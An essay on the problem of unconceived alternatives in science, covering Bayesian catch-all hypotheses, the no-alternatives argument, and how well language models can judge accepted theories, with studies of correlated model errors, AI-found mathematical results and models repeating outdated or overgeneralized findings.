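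Stanford uses "unconceived alternative" to mean a theory that nobody has thought of, that scientists would take seriously if they did, and that the existing evidence supports at least as well as the accepted theory. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, stresses that Stanford is not raising far-fetched doubts about whether the world is an illusion. As evidence that the missed theories were serious, Stanford points out that later scientists accepted them. The philosopher P. D. Magnus, for example, asked whether the evidence available in 1780 supported special relativity as well as it supported classical mechanics, as Muntean (2022) reports in *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"*. It arguably did, though nobody at the time could have listed special relativity as a candidate. Even at the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the two theories'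 predictions differ by only about one part in 100 million, far too little for anyone to measure in 1780.

### Three theories of heredity

Stanford's detailed cases come from the nineteenth-century search for the basis of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed a theory called pangenesis, in which every part of the body gives off tiny particles that gather in the reproductive organs and grow into the corresponding parts of the offspring. A parent's nose, in this theory, directly helps cause the child's nose. According to Stanford, Darwin failed to consider that hereditary material shared by parent and child might cause both noses.

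Francis Galton thought that the fertilized egg contained hereditary particles, some of which developed into the cells of the body while others stayed dormant and passed to the next generation. He was confident about the general approach. In *A Theory of Heredity* (1876), he wrote that the hypothesis of "organic units", which he thought made up the body, "must lie at the foundation of the science of heredity". He missed two possibilities that biologists now accept. The effect of one hereditary unit can depend on the others around it, and hereditary material can encode an organ without turning into it.

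The third case is August Weismann, who thought that a growing embryo divides its hereditary material among its cells, so that a muscle cell ends up with only what makes it a muscle cell. He did not conceive of a process that would leave a full copy in each specialized cell, though nearly all cells have one.

Stanford chose biology because he expected such failures to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics. He also lists similar sequences in other fields, such as theories of disease, which went from unbalanced humors to bad air to contagion to germs. Some of the cases are better evidence of overconfidence than others. Darwin published pangenesis as a "provisional hypothesis", so he may have been only modestly confident in it. Galton's confidence about organic units is a clearer example.

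Stanford thinks this argument is harder to answer than the pessimistic induction. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (Stanford, 2015), he explains that he extrapolates from the record of past scientists, not past theories. Even if today's best theories are far more successful than the ones that failed, as Fahrbach argues, that doesn't show that today's scientists are more imaginative than Darwin. But the difference between the two arguments shouldn't be exaggerated. *What you don't know can't hurt you* (Chakravartty, 2007) describes Stanford's argument as the older worry that evidence can fit more than one theory, combined with a historical argument of the same form as the pessimistic induction. Stanford's argument is also narrower, because it threatens a theory only to the extent that the theory's support comes from eliminating rivals.

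### What the missed theories are evidence of

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith both responded to Stanford's book by pointing out that science as a whole might be good at thinking of rival theories even if each of these biologists was bad at it. The three main cases span only about 25 years, and other biologists found the missing theories fairly soon by historical standards. Stanford replies that the number of serious theories may have no definite limit, in which case no amount of searching would find them all.

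Ruhmkorff answers that Stanford hasn't given evidence that current theories probably have unconceived rivals. Scientists could be bad at thinking of rivals even where none exist, just as people who are bad at spotting tigers may live where there are none. Stanford therefore needs the historical cases, and all of them concern theories that scientists have since replaced. If scientists seldom go back to a theory they had considered and rejected, almost every replaced theory will have lost to one that nobody had thought of at first. Anyone who studies only replaced theories will then find missed rivals whether serious rivals are common or rare. Surviving theories can't correct this bias, because nobody can say for certain that they have no unconceived rivals. A series of incompatible theories about one thing, such as heredity, also contains at most one true theory, so the earlier ones were bound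 to look false today.

*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* reaches a similar result from the question of which missed theories matter. If only real possibilities count, chemists who failed to think of phlogiston missed nothing, since phlogiston doesn't exist. Then the only clear failure of imagination in each field is that earlier scientists had not thought of today's theory.

These objections weaken the evidence from the cases but may not eliminate it. Suppose that a field has either 4 or 40 serious theories, with equal probability, and that exactly one of them is true. Scientists think of the theories one at a time, in random order, and drop each false one. The first three theories will all be false in 25% of cases if there are 4 candidates, and in 92.5% of cases if there are 40. If the field wasn't chosen because of its failures, three failures in a row therefore favor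 the larger number by nearly four to one, as Stanford would expect. But the fourth theory now has a 0.23 probability of being true, compared with 0.14 for the first theory when it was new. Past failures can make it more probable that many rivals remain unconceived, yet still leave the current theory more likely to be true than its predecessors were when they were new, because each failure removed a false candidate.

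The result depends heavily on the choice of 4 and 40, and nobody knows the real numbers. This is a problem for realists too. Ruhmkorff grants that to fully believe the theory that survives an elimination, they need some reason to think unconceived rivals are unlikely, and that they have not given one.

### Giving "something else" a probability

Probability theory has a way to make room for missing rivals. Alongside the theories that people have proposed, we can add a catch-all hypothesis, that none of them is true. The credences in the theories and the catch-all then have to add up to 1. If T is the accepted theory, R a known rival and C the catch-all, Bayes' rule gives the credence in T after some evidence E:

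P(T | E) = P(E | T) P(T) / [P(E | T) P(T) + P(E | R) P(R) + P(E | C) P(C)]

Here P(T) is the prior, the credence in T before considering the evidence E, and P(E | T) is the probability of E if T is true.

Before the experiment that found Fresnel's bright spot in the shadow of a disc, a physicist might have given the wave theory of light, including its ether, a prior of 0.5, the particle theory 0.3, and the catch-all 0.2. If the chance of a bright spot is 0.9 under the wave theory and 0.01 under the particle theory, the first two products in the formula are 0.45 and 0.003. The third is 0.2 times the chance of a bright spot if light is something nobody has thought of.

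| Chance of the spot under the catch-all | Wave theory afterwards | Particle theory afterwards | Catch-all afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Below 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | Below 0.01 | 0.28 |

The experiment nearly eliminates the particle theory in every row. But the final credence in the wave theory varies from 0.99 to 0.71, and the physicist has no good way to choose between the rows. In the last row, the credence in the catch-all goes up.

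A definite theory usually implies how probable a result is. The catch-all is a mixture of unknown theories, so the probability of a result under it is the average of the probabilities under those theories, weighted by how probable each theory is. Nobody can calculate that average without knowing what the theories are. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that doing so would require predicting the future course of science. Abner Shimony, who suggested using a catch-all in 1970, thought that even its prior probability should not have a number, according to Wenmackers and Romeijn.

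Salmon preferred to compare only the theories on the list. The odds of the wave theory against the particle theory were 5 to 3 before the experiment and 150 to 1 after it, whatever number the catch-all receives. This kind of comparison is often enough to decide which theory to work on, but it doesn't settle how confident to be in the wave theory, because both theories could be false.

The theories missing in this case included Maxwell's electromagnetic theory and quantum theory, which both predict the bright spot about as firmly as Fresnel's theory did. To the extent that the catch-all's prior belonged to theories like these, 0.9 was the right chance of the bright spot given the catch-all, and 0.71 was a better credence than 0.99 in Fresnel's theory, which included the ether.

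More evidence of the same kind would not have helped much. Suppose that half of the catch-all's prior belongs to theories that give such results a chance of 0.9, as the wave theory does, and half to theories that give them a chance of 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the first result raises the credence in the wave theory to 0.81. A second, independent result raises it to 0.83. It then stays there however many more results follow, because almost all the remaining doubt concerns theories that predict the same things. Only an experiment for which those theories and the wave theory make different predictions could raise it further, and nobody can deliberately design one without knowing what the theories are.

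Leaving out the catch-all to avoid these difficulties amounts to giving it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. A physicist who did this before Maxwell proposed his theory could never come to believe it by Bayes' rule, however accurate its predictions were.

### When a failed search counts as evidence

The catch-all's share would be less arbitrary if it reflected how hard scientists had looked for rivals. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) work out when failing to find rivals should raise credence in the accepted theory. They reason that a search is more likely to fail if there are few rivals to find, and that a theory with few possible rivals is more likely to be right.

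They prove that a failed search for rivals raises credence in the theory if five assumptions hold. First, someone who already knew the number of rivals would learn nothing more about the theory from the failure. Second, the number of rivals is independent of how difficult the problem is. Third, extra rivals never make failure more likely, and extra difficulty never makes it less likely. Fourth, extra rivals never make it more likely that scientists have already found the right theory. Fifth, the number of rivals is uncertain, and for at least two possible numbers, the smaller makes both a failed search and the theory's being right more likely than the larger does.

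These are mild assumptions, and the second may be unnecessary. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general theorem without it. The result holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many rivals, as long as they aren't certain.

Here, "right" means empirically adequate, not true. Dawid and colleagues prove their result only for empirical adequacy because anyone can invent endless versions of a theory that differ only in ways nobody could observe. They count theories as one if they make the same predictions or differ only in a detail such as the value of a parameter. By this standard, Hall's law of gravity with an exponent of −2.00000016 would not be a new theory, but general relativity would.

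The theorem leaves open how much the credence should rise. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or many, and deserves a credence of 0.9 if it has none and 0.3 if it has many. Before a search for rivals, its credence is 0.6. If it has no rivals, the search is certain to fail. If it has many and the problem is easy, a thorough search might fail only 10% of the time, and a failure would raise the credence to 0.85. If the problem is so hard that the search would fail 90% of the time even with many rivals, a failure raises the credence only to 0.62. If nobody looked, the lack of known rivals is no evidence, and the credence stays at 0.6.

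Scientists seldom know how hard their problem is. If the easy and hard cases are equally likely, a failed search for alternatives raises the credence in the theory from 0.6 to 0.7. It also raises the credence that the problem is hard from 0.5 to 0.63, a proportionally larger increase. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search can be better evidence that a problem is too hard for current science than that the accepted theory is right.

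The best example in *Inferring the unconfirmed* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) is the Higgs mechanism, which physicists use to explain how elementary particles can have mass. According to the paper, physicists were fairly sure from the mid-1980s that the Higgs particle existed, because nothing else seemed to make particle physics consistent. Experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, later found it. Physicists had trusted the general mechanism but had no particular confidence in any one detailed version of it. Defenders of string theory, a proposed unified theory of matter and forces, argue in a similar way, but so far no experiment has confirmed their theory.

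One success doesn't show how reliable such arguments are. A physicist in Maxwell's time could have argued for the ether in the same way, since nobody had a good account of light waves without a medium. Dawid and colleagues suggest looking at the field's record. If similar theories in a research program have repeatedly made correct predictions, they argue, serious rivals are probably scarce there. They leave this suggestion informal. Tushar Menon has since objected that the argument has a sizeable effect only for someone who starts with implausible credences about the number of rivals. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the credences it needs are plausible in a successful field. Even if he is right, the argument raises confidence much more for theories in fields with a good record than for theories in new or struggling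 ones.

### Whether scientists now search better

How much a failed search for rival theories counts also depends on how good scientists are at finding them. Godfrey-Smith argues that scientific communities are now much larger than in the nineteenth century and share information better, which should help them find rivals. Stanford accepts that today's communities are almost certainly better at testing and applying theories, but in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* he argues that they have become worse at thinking of fundamentally new ones.

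He attributes this to changes in how scientists earn a living. In the mid-nineteenth century science became a paid profession, and scientists came to depend on their colleagues' opinion of their work. After the Second World War, governments began to fund academic research mainly through proposals that other scientists review in advance, so researchers had to persuade experts in the accepted theory before they could start work. Large projects have since put many younger scientists under senior ones, although the historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that newcomers were the most likely source of radical change.

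Stanford supports this with evidence about peer review and research funding. Mahoney found in 1977 that reviewers were more likely to recommend a paper for publication if it agreed with their presumed views. In 2000 Resch and colleagues gave reviewers fictitious studies, and the reviewers rated studies of conventional treatments above equally strong studies of unorthodox ones. At the US National Institutes of Health, the median age at which a researcher with a PhD first led a grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. The share of competitive awards won by researchers under 40 fell from over half in 1980 to less than 17% in 2003. To answer the point about shared information, Stanford cites Kevin Zollman's models of scientific communities, in which scientists who share more information agree sooner but are also more likely to settle on a mistaken theory.

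This is good evidence that reviewers and funders are cautious, but weaker evidence that scientists now conceive of fewer rival theories, because it doesn't include a count of the theories conceived in either period. The rising age of grant holders may partly reflect longer training and an older workforce. Darwin and Galton had private incomes and didn't need a panel's approval, yet they are two of Stanford's own examples of scientists who missed the right theory. Stanford admits it is hard to weigh the changes he describes against the gains in size and organization. The balance could shift again if AI systems turn out to be good at finding rivals.

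Caution in funding matters for credences even if the total number of new theories has not fallen. If reviewers turn away radical proposals, a field may well fail to produce a rival even when good ones exist, so its failure is weaker evidence for the accepted theory. Realists therefore have a reason to fund a serious search for radical alternatives, because the accepted theory can become more credible if that search fails. Dellsén, in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*, discusses Stanford's contrary argument that realists have little reason to encourage such work because they think radical alternatives are unlikely to be even approximately true.

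### Making room for a theory when it arrives

Bayes' rule only revises credences in hypotheses that are already on the list, so it doesn't cover cases when someone thinks of a new theory. Wenmackers and Romeijn add a second rule for these cases, as part of what they call open-minded Bayesianism.

Their example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come out positive. The chance of this is 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 3 in 10,000 for a careless one. If she gave the two hypotheses equal priors, her credence that the kitchen is careless should now be above 0.999999. But the result was very improbable under both hypotheses, so she considers a third, that her test strips were contaminated.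 In that case all five tests would certainly come out positive.

Under the new rule, she takes a prior for contaminated strips out of the catch-all and keeps the ratio between the two older hypotheses the same. She then applies Bayes' rule to the five results as if the new hypothesis had been on the list from the start. With equal priors for all three, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Her credence in a careless kitchen, assuming that one of the three hypotheses is true, drops from above 0.999999 to about 0.0003, although she has tested no more dishes. Equal priors may favor the new hypothesis too much. But even if its prior were 100 times lower than that of a careless kitchen, contaminated strips would still be about 31 times as probable after the five results.

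The rest of the time, Wenmackers and Romeijn would have the inspector state her credences only on the supposition that one of the listed hypotheses is true. As Shimony recommended, they don't assign a number to the catch-all's prior. This answers the philosopher John Earman's worry that each new theory would take its prior from an ever smaller remainder, until later theories had little chance. They accept the drawback that the inspector never gets an unconditional credence.

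Open-minded Bayesianism also has a mathematical weakness. Under the usual conditions, someone who follows Bayes' rule and has the true hypothesis on their list will, with enough evidence, make nearly the same predictions as that hypothesis. Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method doesn't preserve this guarantee, and propose a revision that preserves a version of it.

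A conditional credence is still useful if the person stating it makes the condition clear. After seeing the bright spot, the physicist in the earlier example could have said that the wave theory was 99% likely if one of the two proposed theories was true. To give an unconditional figure, the physicist would have had to put a number on the catch-all. If the physicist had given it a prior of 0.2 but had no view about how probable it made the spot, they could only have said that the wave theory was between 69% and 99% likely.

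## Is a model trained on today's literature better placed than a scientist to judge it?

A large language model has been trained on far more scientific writing than any scientist could read, from nearly every field. But most of what it has learned about an accepted theory comes from people who already accept it and often repeat one another. Judging a theory requires weighing the evidence for it and estimating how likely it is that scientists have missed a better one. Models have real advantages in searching for missed theories, but it is much less clear that they have any in weighing evidence.

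### Repetition and evidence

In the first stage of training, every occurrence of a claim pushes the model a little further toward repeating it. Developers delete many exact copies from the training text, but rewordings stay in, so a claim made in a thousand textbooks affects the model far more than one made in a single careful paper. This would be harmless if authors repeated claims in proportion to the evidence for them. To some extent they do, which is partly why people now write so much more about germs than about bad air as a cause of disease. But authors also repeat a claim because it is easy to teach, or because someone they trust made it.

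How much ten favorable reports should raise confidence in a theory depends on whether they are independent. Suppose the theory starts with odds of 1 to 100, a credence of about 0.01, and a favorable report is three times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Ten independent reports multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which raises the credence to 0.998. If nine of the reports copy the first, the odds only triple, and the credence rises to 0.03. If the ten reports come from three laboratories that each reused their own data, the odds increase 27-fold, and the credence rises to 0.21. The ten texts could look much alike in all three cases.

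A specialist often knows that ten papers rely on the same telescope or the same group of patients. A model can sometimes work this out if someone asks and the papers say where their data came from, but learning to predict the next word doesn't require working it out. Scientists also absorb a lot through repetition, since they learn most of their science from textbooks and colleagues.

Mathematics provided an example in 2026. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the school method takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen found a method with a smaller exponent in the late 1960s, and many researchers came to believe that better methods would bring the exponent as close to 2 as anyone liked. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed "extreme confidence"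 in this. He was sceptical because he knew of no strong argument for it, although he had none against it either. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the lowest limit for the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that nobody can therefore multiply large matrices almost as fast as they can write down the entries. Someone who relied on the number of experts who believed in 2 would have been more confident in it than someone who looked at the arguments.

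The literature also contains little about theories that scientists gave up or never published. A model may have been trained on thousands of detailed accounts of an accepted theory's successes, but only a paragraph or two on why each rival failed. A researcher who spent two years on one of those rivals may know how close it came to working.

Research done by AI also leaves most failures unreported. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 papers in which an unreleased model fully or partly solved open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and that only ten of the proofs came with a summary of its attempts. A later model trained on the release would have data on hundreds of successes and almost none on the thousands of failures.

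### Whether several models count as several opinions

If one model's judgment is doubtful, we can ask other models, but their agreement tells us less if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that guessed at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

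Models from the same developer or with similar designs had more errors in common. But the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them in different ways. Some of this correlation may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key would produce shared errors among independent people too. Even so, correlated errors make agreement between models weaker evidence that they are right.

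Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make the same mistakes. As a rough illustration, suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly, and they agree on an answer. If their errors are independent, that answer has a 94% chance of being right. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time, and that they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. The chance that their shared answer is right falls to 84%.

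Models can also give similar answers when there is no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Thinking of a rival to a physical theory is also an open-ended task, though a very different one from writing a metaphor. A researcher who asked ten models for rival theories might get much the same short list ten times and wrongly conclude that the search was thorough. The leading models of late 2026 may be more varied than the ones in these two studies, but Kim, Garg and colleagues found that better models had more errors in common, so progress alone may not make them more varied.

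### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

Scientists who use AI could end up studying a narrower range of topics too. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those that relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders more than a year earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.6% reduction in the range of topics scientists studied and 22% less engagement between scientists. The paper links this to a shift toward areas with plentiful data.

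This is only moderately good evidence that AI narrows science. Scientists who take up AI may already prefer popular, data-rich topics, and a 4.6% reduction is small. Also, much of the AI in these papers was data-analysis software rather than language models that propose theories. But if the effect is real, it makes accepted theories harder for scientists and later models to judge. When scientists crowd into the same areas, their failure to find rival theories elsewhere is weaker evidence that none exist. They also write more papers on the popular topics, and later models learn from those papers.

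### Searching where people have not

Models have some advantages in the search for rival theories. They have no grants or promotions to lose, so they don't face the career pressures that Stanford blames for conservatism among scientists. But training may also push them toward accepted views, because the people who rate their answers may prefer orthodox ones.

A better-supported advantage is that models have read across many fields. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number can't grow much faster than n. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model refuted the conjecture in 2026. The problem is geometric, but the model used advanced results from algebraic number theory, the study of generalized whole numbers. It constructed sets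 in which the number of pairs grows as n to a power that exceeds 1 by only about 10⁻³⁸. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the power to about 1.014.

In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, Spelda and Stritecky propose using machine learning to address the problem of unconceived alternatives. They think scientists miss possibilities partly because they share human habits of thought, so a system that learns from observations in a different way might find some of what they miss. They suggest a generative adversarial network, which consists of two competing neural networks. The generator turns random noise into artificial observations, and the discriminator estimates whether each observation it receives is real or artificial. Both improve until the discriminator can no longer tell the difference.

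If this works, the generator has learned the pattern behind the data and can produce plausible observations that nobody has made. Scientists would then build theories that also account for those observations. A rival theory that fits the existing data but predicts something new would be less likely to surprise them.

Spelda and Stritecky admit that a generator may reproduce its training data, or may keep producing a few kinds of output and miss the rest, which they say always happens to some degree. They also admit that nobody can test enough of a complex program's possible paths to know its error rate in advance. They answer that scientists can still check afterwards whether a particular network suits a particular problem.

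A more basic problem is that an artificial observation reflects patterns in the network's training data, so it isn't evidence about the world. A network trained on the positions of planets before 1900 would produce more data on slow-moving planets, and nothing about how velocities combine near the speed of light. The method therefore looks more useful for filling gaps within the range of existing data than for finding theories that differ from the accepted one outside that range. In *Expanding Observability via Human-Machine Cooperation*, Spelda and Stritecky describe a division of labor that is easier to defend, in which the network's output prompts people to imagine new possibilities and people do the theorizing.

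Unlike these networks, language models learn mostly from human writing, so they pick up many of the habits of thought that Spelda and Stritecky hoped to escape. But they can state a theory in words and equations, which a generator of artificial observations can't do.

A search by language models could also make the lack of known rivals stronger evidence for a theory, as in the no-alternatives argument. Take the earlier theory, which deserves a credence of 0.9 if it has no rivals and 0.3 if it has many. Suppose that if there were many rivals, people would have an even chance of finding none of them. Their failure to find any then raises the credence from 0.6 to 0.7. If models search independently, with the same chance of missing them all, and also find none, the credence rises to 0.78. If models miss exactly what people miss, it stays at 0.7.

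### What a model's successes are evidence of

In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) ask whether the realists' argument that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not true also covers AI systems. One of their examples is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. They argue that the best explanation of such a system's success is that it accurately represents important aspects of its subject. They conclude that if the argument works for scientific theories, it works for AI systems too.

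The conclusion depends on the original argument, so it shares that argument's weaknesses, including its reliance on an unknown base rate. A system can also predict well without representing the deeper causes, just as Fresnel's equations correctly predicted reflections even though the ether he assumed doesn't exist.

If a language model predicts text well, the best explanation is that it represents what people write. A model trained on the physics journals of 1880 could have predicted sentences about the ether very well, but this would have been no evidence that the ether existed. Success at proving new theorems is much better evidence that a model has got something right beyond what people say.

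### Results that experts did not expect

The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Murtagh (2026) writes in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* that mathematicians believed for millennia that no method was faster, until a 23-year-old found one in 1960. By 2021, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven had reduced the number of steps to roughly n log n. Harvey (2026) says in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that experts widely believed this was the limit. One of OpenAI's October papers gives a method that takes fewer steps.

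The model found the improvement, but the new algorithm builds directly on the one that Harvey and van der Hoeven published. Harvey then spent two weeks trying to understand the new paper, mostly by questioning another model, Claude Fable 5.1, and understood only a small part of it.

The improvement replaces log n by log n raised to a power slightly below 1. In the first version, the power was below 1 by only 2⁻¹⁸², or about 10⁻⁵⁵. Even for a number with 10⁸⁰ digits, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, this lowers n log n by less than one part in 10⁵⁰. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use. Harvey still considers it a huge theoretical advance, because it reduces the number of steps by a factor that eventually outgrows all the gains since 1971 combined. The belief that n log n is the limit was false as an exact claim, but it remains an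 excellent approximation for any number anyone could write down.

Other results from the autumn of 2026 also settled questions about which experts had formed expectations beforehand. Aaronson and Harvey describe several of them.

| Question | What experts expected | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can two n-digit numbers be multiplied in fewer than about n log n steps? | No | Yes |
| What is the exponent of matrix multiplication? | Many were confident of 2 | 9/4 |
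| Can a quantum computer carry out any operation efficiently, given the right yes-or-no lookup table? | Mostly no | Yes |
| Does randomness help a computer with very little memory to solve more problems? | No | No |
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, true? | Divided | Yes |

Three of the five answers went against the prevailing expectation, but that isn't a fair estimate of how often experts are wrong, because people talk about the surprises. Harvey says most of the other startling results in the October release "were at least supposed to be true". Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, but a counterexample can refute a claim that nobody believed. To find out how well calibrated mathematicians were, someone would have needed to record their credences on all 4,000 problems beforehand.

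These results are strong evidence that models can find things experts had wrongly thought impossible, but not that the models' own credences were better. If someone had asked the same model in September whether n log n was the limit, it might well have repeated the standard view.

### A loophole in an accepted theory

In February 2026, *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues) corrected a common assumption in particle physics. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To find the probability that colliding gluons produce particular particles, physicists calculate a number called a scattering amplitude. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes how its spin lines up with its motion. Physicists had often presumed that, at the simplest level of approximation, the amplitude for four or more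 gluons is zero when one has minus helicity and the rest have plus.

The usual argument that the amplitude is zero counts factors in the calculation. Each of the n gluons contributes a vector that describes its polarization. A convenient mathematical choice makes all these vectors perpendicular to one another, so the amplitude can be nonzero only if each vector pairs with a momentum. The calculation supplies at most n − 2 momenta, so the amplitude must be zero. This argument fails when the momenta line up in a special way that the paper calls half-collinear, because the convenient choice doesn't work there. This alignment can't happen in the same way in ordinary spacetime, because it requires either momenta that are complex numbers or a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time.

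The physicists chose the problem and worked out the cases with up to six gluons. The expression for six gluons has 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro then proposed a simple formula for any number of gluons in one type of decay. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model proved the formula after running for 12 hours, and the physicists spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

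The presumption that these amplitudes are zero shows how little repetition can add to the evidence for a claim. If the physicists who repeated it all relied on the same argument, their agreement did not protect against a gap in that argument. The presumption is still right in most circumstances. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) derives it again for more than three particles and notes the half-collinear exception.

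But the result gives no reason to doubt the accepted theory of gluons, because the new formula follows from it. Physicists had been wrong about one of the theory's implications. OpenAI's follow-up, *Extending single minus amplitudes to gravitons*, describes how GPT-5.2 Pro, given the gluon paper, constructed similar amplitudes for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. This work also extended existing ideas rather than producing a rival to them.

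### Why a new theory is harder to check than a proof

Mathematicians can accept a proof they don't understand if a program such as Lean has checked every step. Harvey wrote that a Lean proof would greatly increase his confidence in the multiplication algorithm if an expert had confirmed that the formal statement matched the intended one. Checking is also cheap enough that a model can fail often. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of the 372 results cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, so the model could fail on about 3,600 problems and still produce hundreds of theorems.

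A rival to an empirical theory must be consistent and fit the existing evidence, and models can help check both. It must then pass experiments where its predictions differ from the accepted theory's. Such experiments can require new instruments and take decades, as the search for the Higgs particle did. A model that produced 4,000 consistent theories of dark matter, all compatible with the existing data, would have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to pick out the true one. Researchers can give models quick experimental feedback in simulated worlds, but a program determines the laws of those worlds.

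In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argued that the October results might come from a clever combination of Lean and artificial training data, and might not generalize beyond fields where answers can be verified. That seems too pessimistic about finding candidate theories, since thinking of an unexpected construction is useful in physics too. But it is a fair warning about judging them, because a high success rate in mathematics doesn't show how often a model's preferred theory would survive an experiment.

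A rival theory can be useful before anyone can test it. If a model had proposed special relativity in 1780, nobody could have measured the difference between its predictions and those of classical mechanics. But physicists would have had a specific alternative to the accepted theory, and would have known how precise their measurements needed to be. Michelson and Morley reached that precision in 1887, while trying to detect the Earth's motion through the ether.

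## What goes wrong when a model is too sure or too doubtful?

A model that is too sure may present a finding as current after researchers have replaced it, as general when the study was narrow, or as settled when experts still disagree. It may also overstate how sure the experts are, or neglect experimental results that contradict an accepted theory. A model that is too doubtful may treat a settled question as open, give up a correct answer because a user keeps objecting, or help someone argue for a theory that has almost no support. Most research on these failures concerns single findings and everyday facts, so it is better evidence of how the errors arise than of how often models make them about a theory like general relativity.

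### Repeating findings that researchers have replaced

Doctors sometimes give a child antibiotics for months to prevent another urinary tract infection. In 2011 a review concluded that the evidence was too poor to tell whether this works. In 2019 an updated review concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small and doctors have to weigh it against antibiotic resistance. Both reviews came from Cochrane, the best-known organization for systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies relevant to a question.

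*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) used such updates to test whether models repeat outdated medical conclusions. The researchers gathered 16,501 Cochrane reviews and had a language model turn each into a question with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and its verdict had changed on 512 of them. Eight models answered those 512 questions from memory and gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time.

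That figure alone is weak evidence that models favor older findings, because a random pick among the three verdicts would be the outdated one a third of the time. Six of the models matched the outdated verdicts slightly better than the latest ones, and two did the reverse. The models' explanations are better evidence, because they often cited decade-old reviews. Vladika and colleagues found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict.

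The likely cause is repetition in the training text. In the public training text of one of the models, OLMo 2, the oldest reviews appear most often, because people have had the longest time to cite and discuss them. The knowledge cutoff explains little, since the models' training text ran into 2023 and most of the newer verdicts were older than that. A patient who asks one of these models about a treatment gets a fluent answer with no sign that it is out of date. Adding the top search result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, improved the answers, but models sometimes repeat what they have memorized even when given newer text.

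### Stating results more broadly than the study did

One clinical trial found that the drug dulaglutide, taken weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B model described the drug in its summary of the trial as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses and the 26-week period.

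The example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The study counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without giving a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. The table gives the share of the 100 medical abstracts, and of some models' summaries of them, that had a broad conclusion.

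| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Most of the models tested this way did worse when asked to be accurate. The exceptions were the Claude models, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

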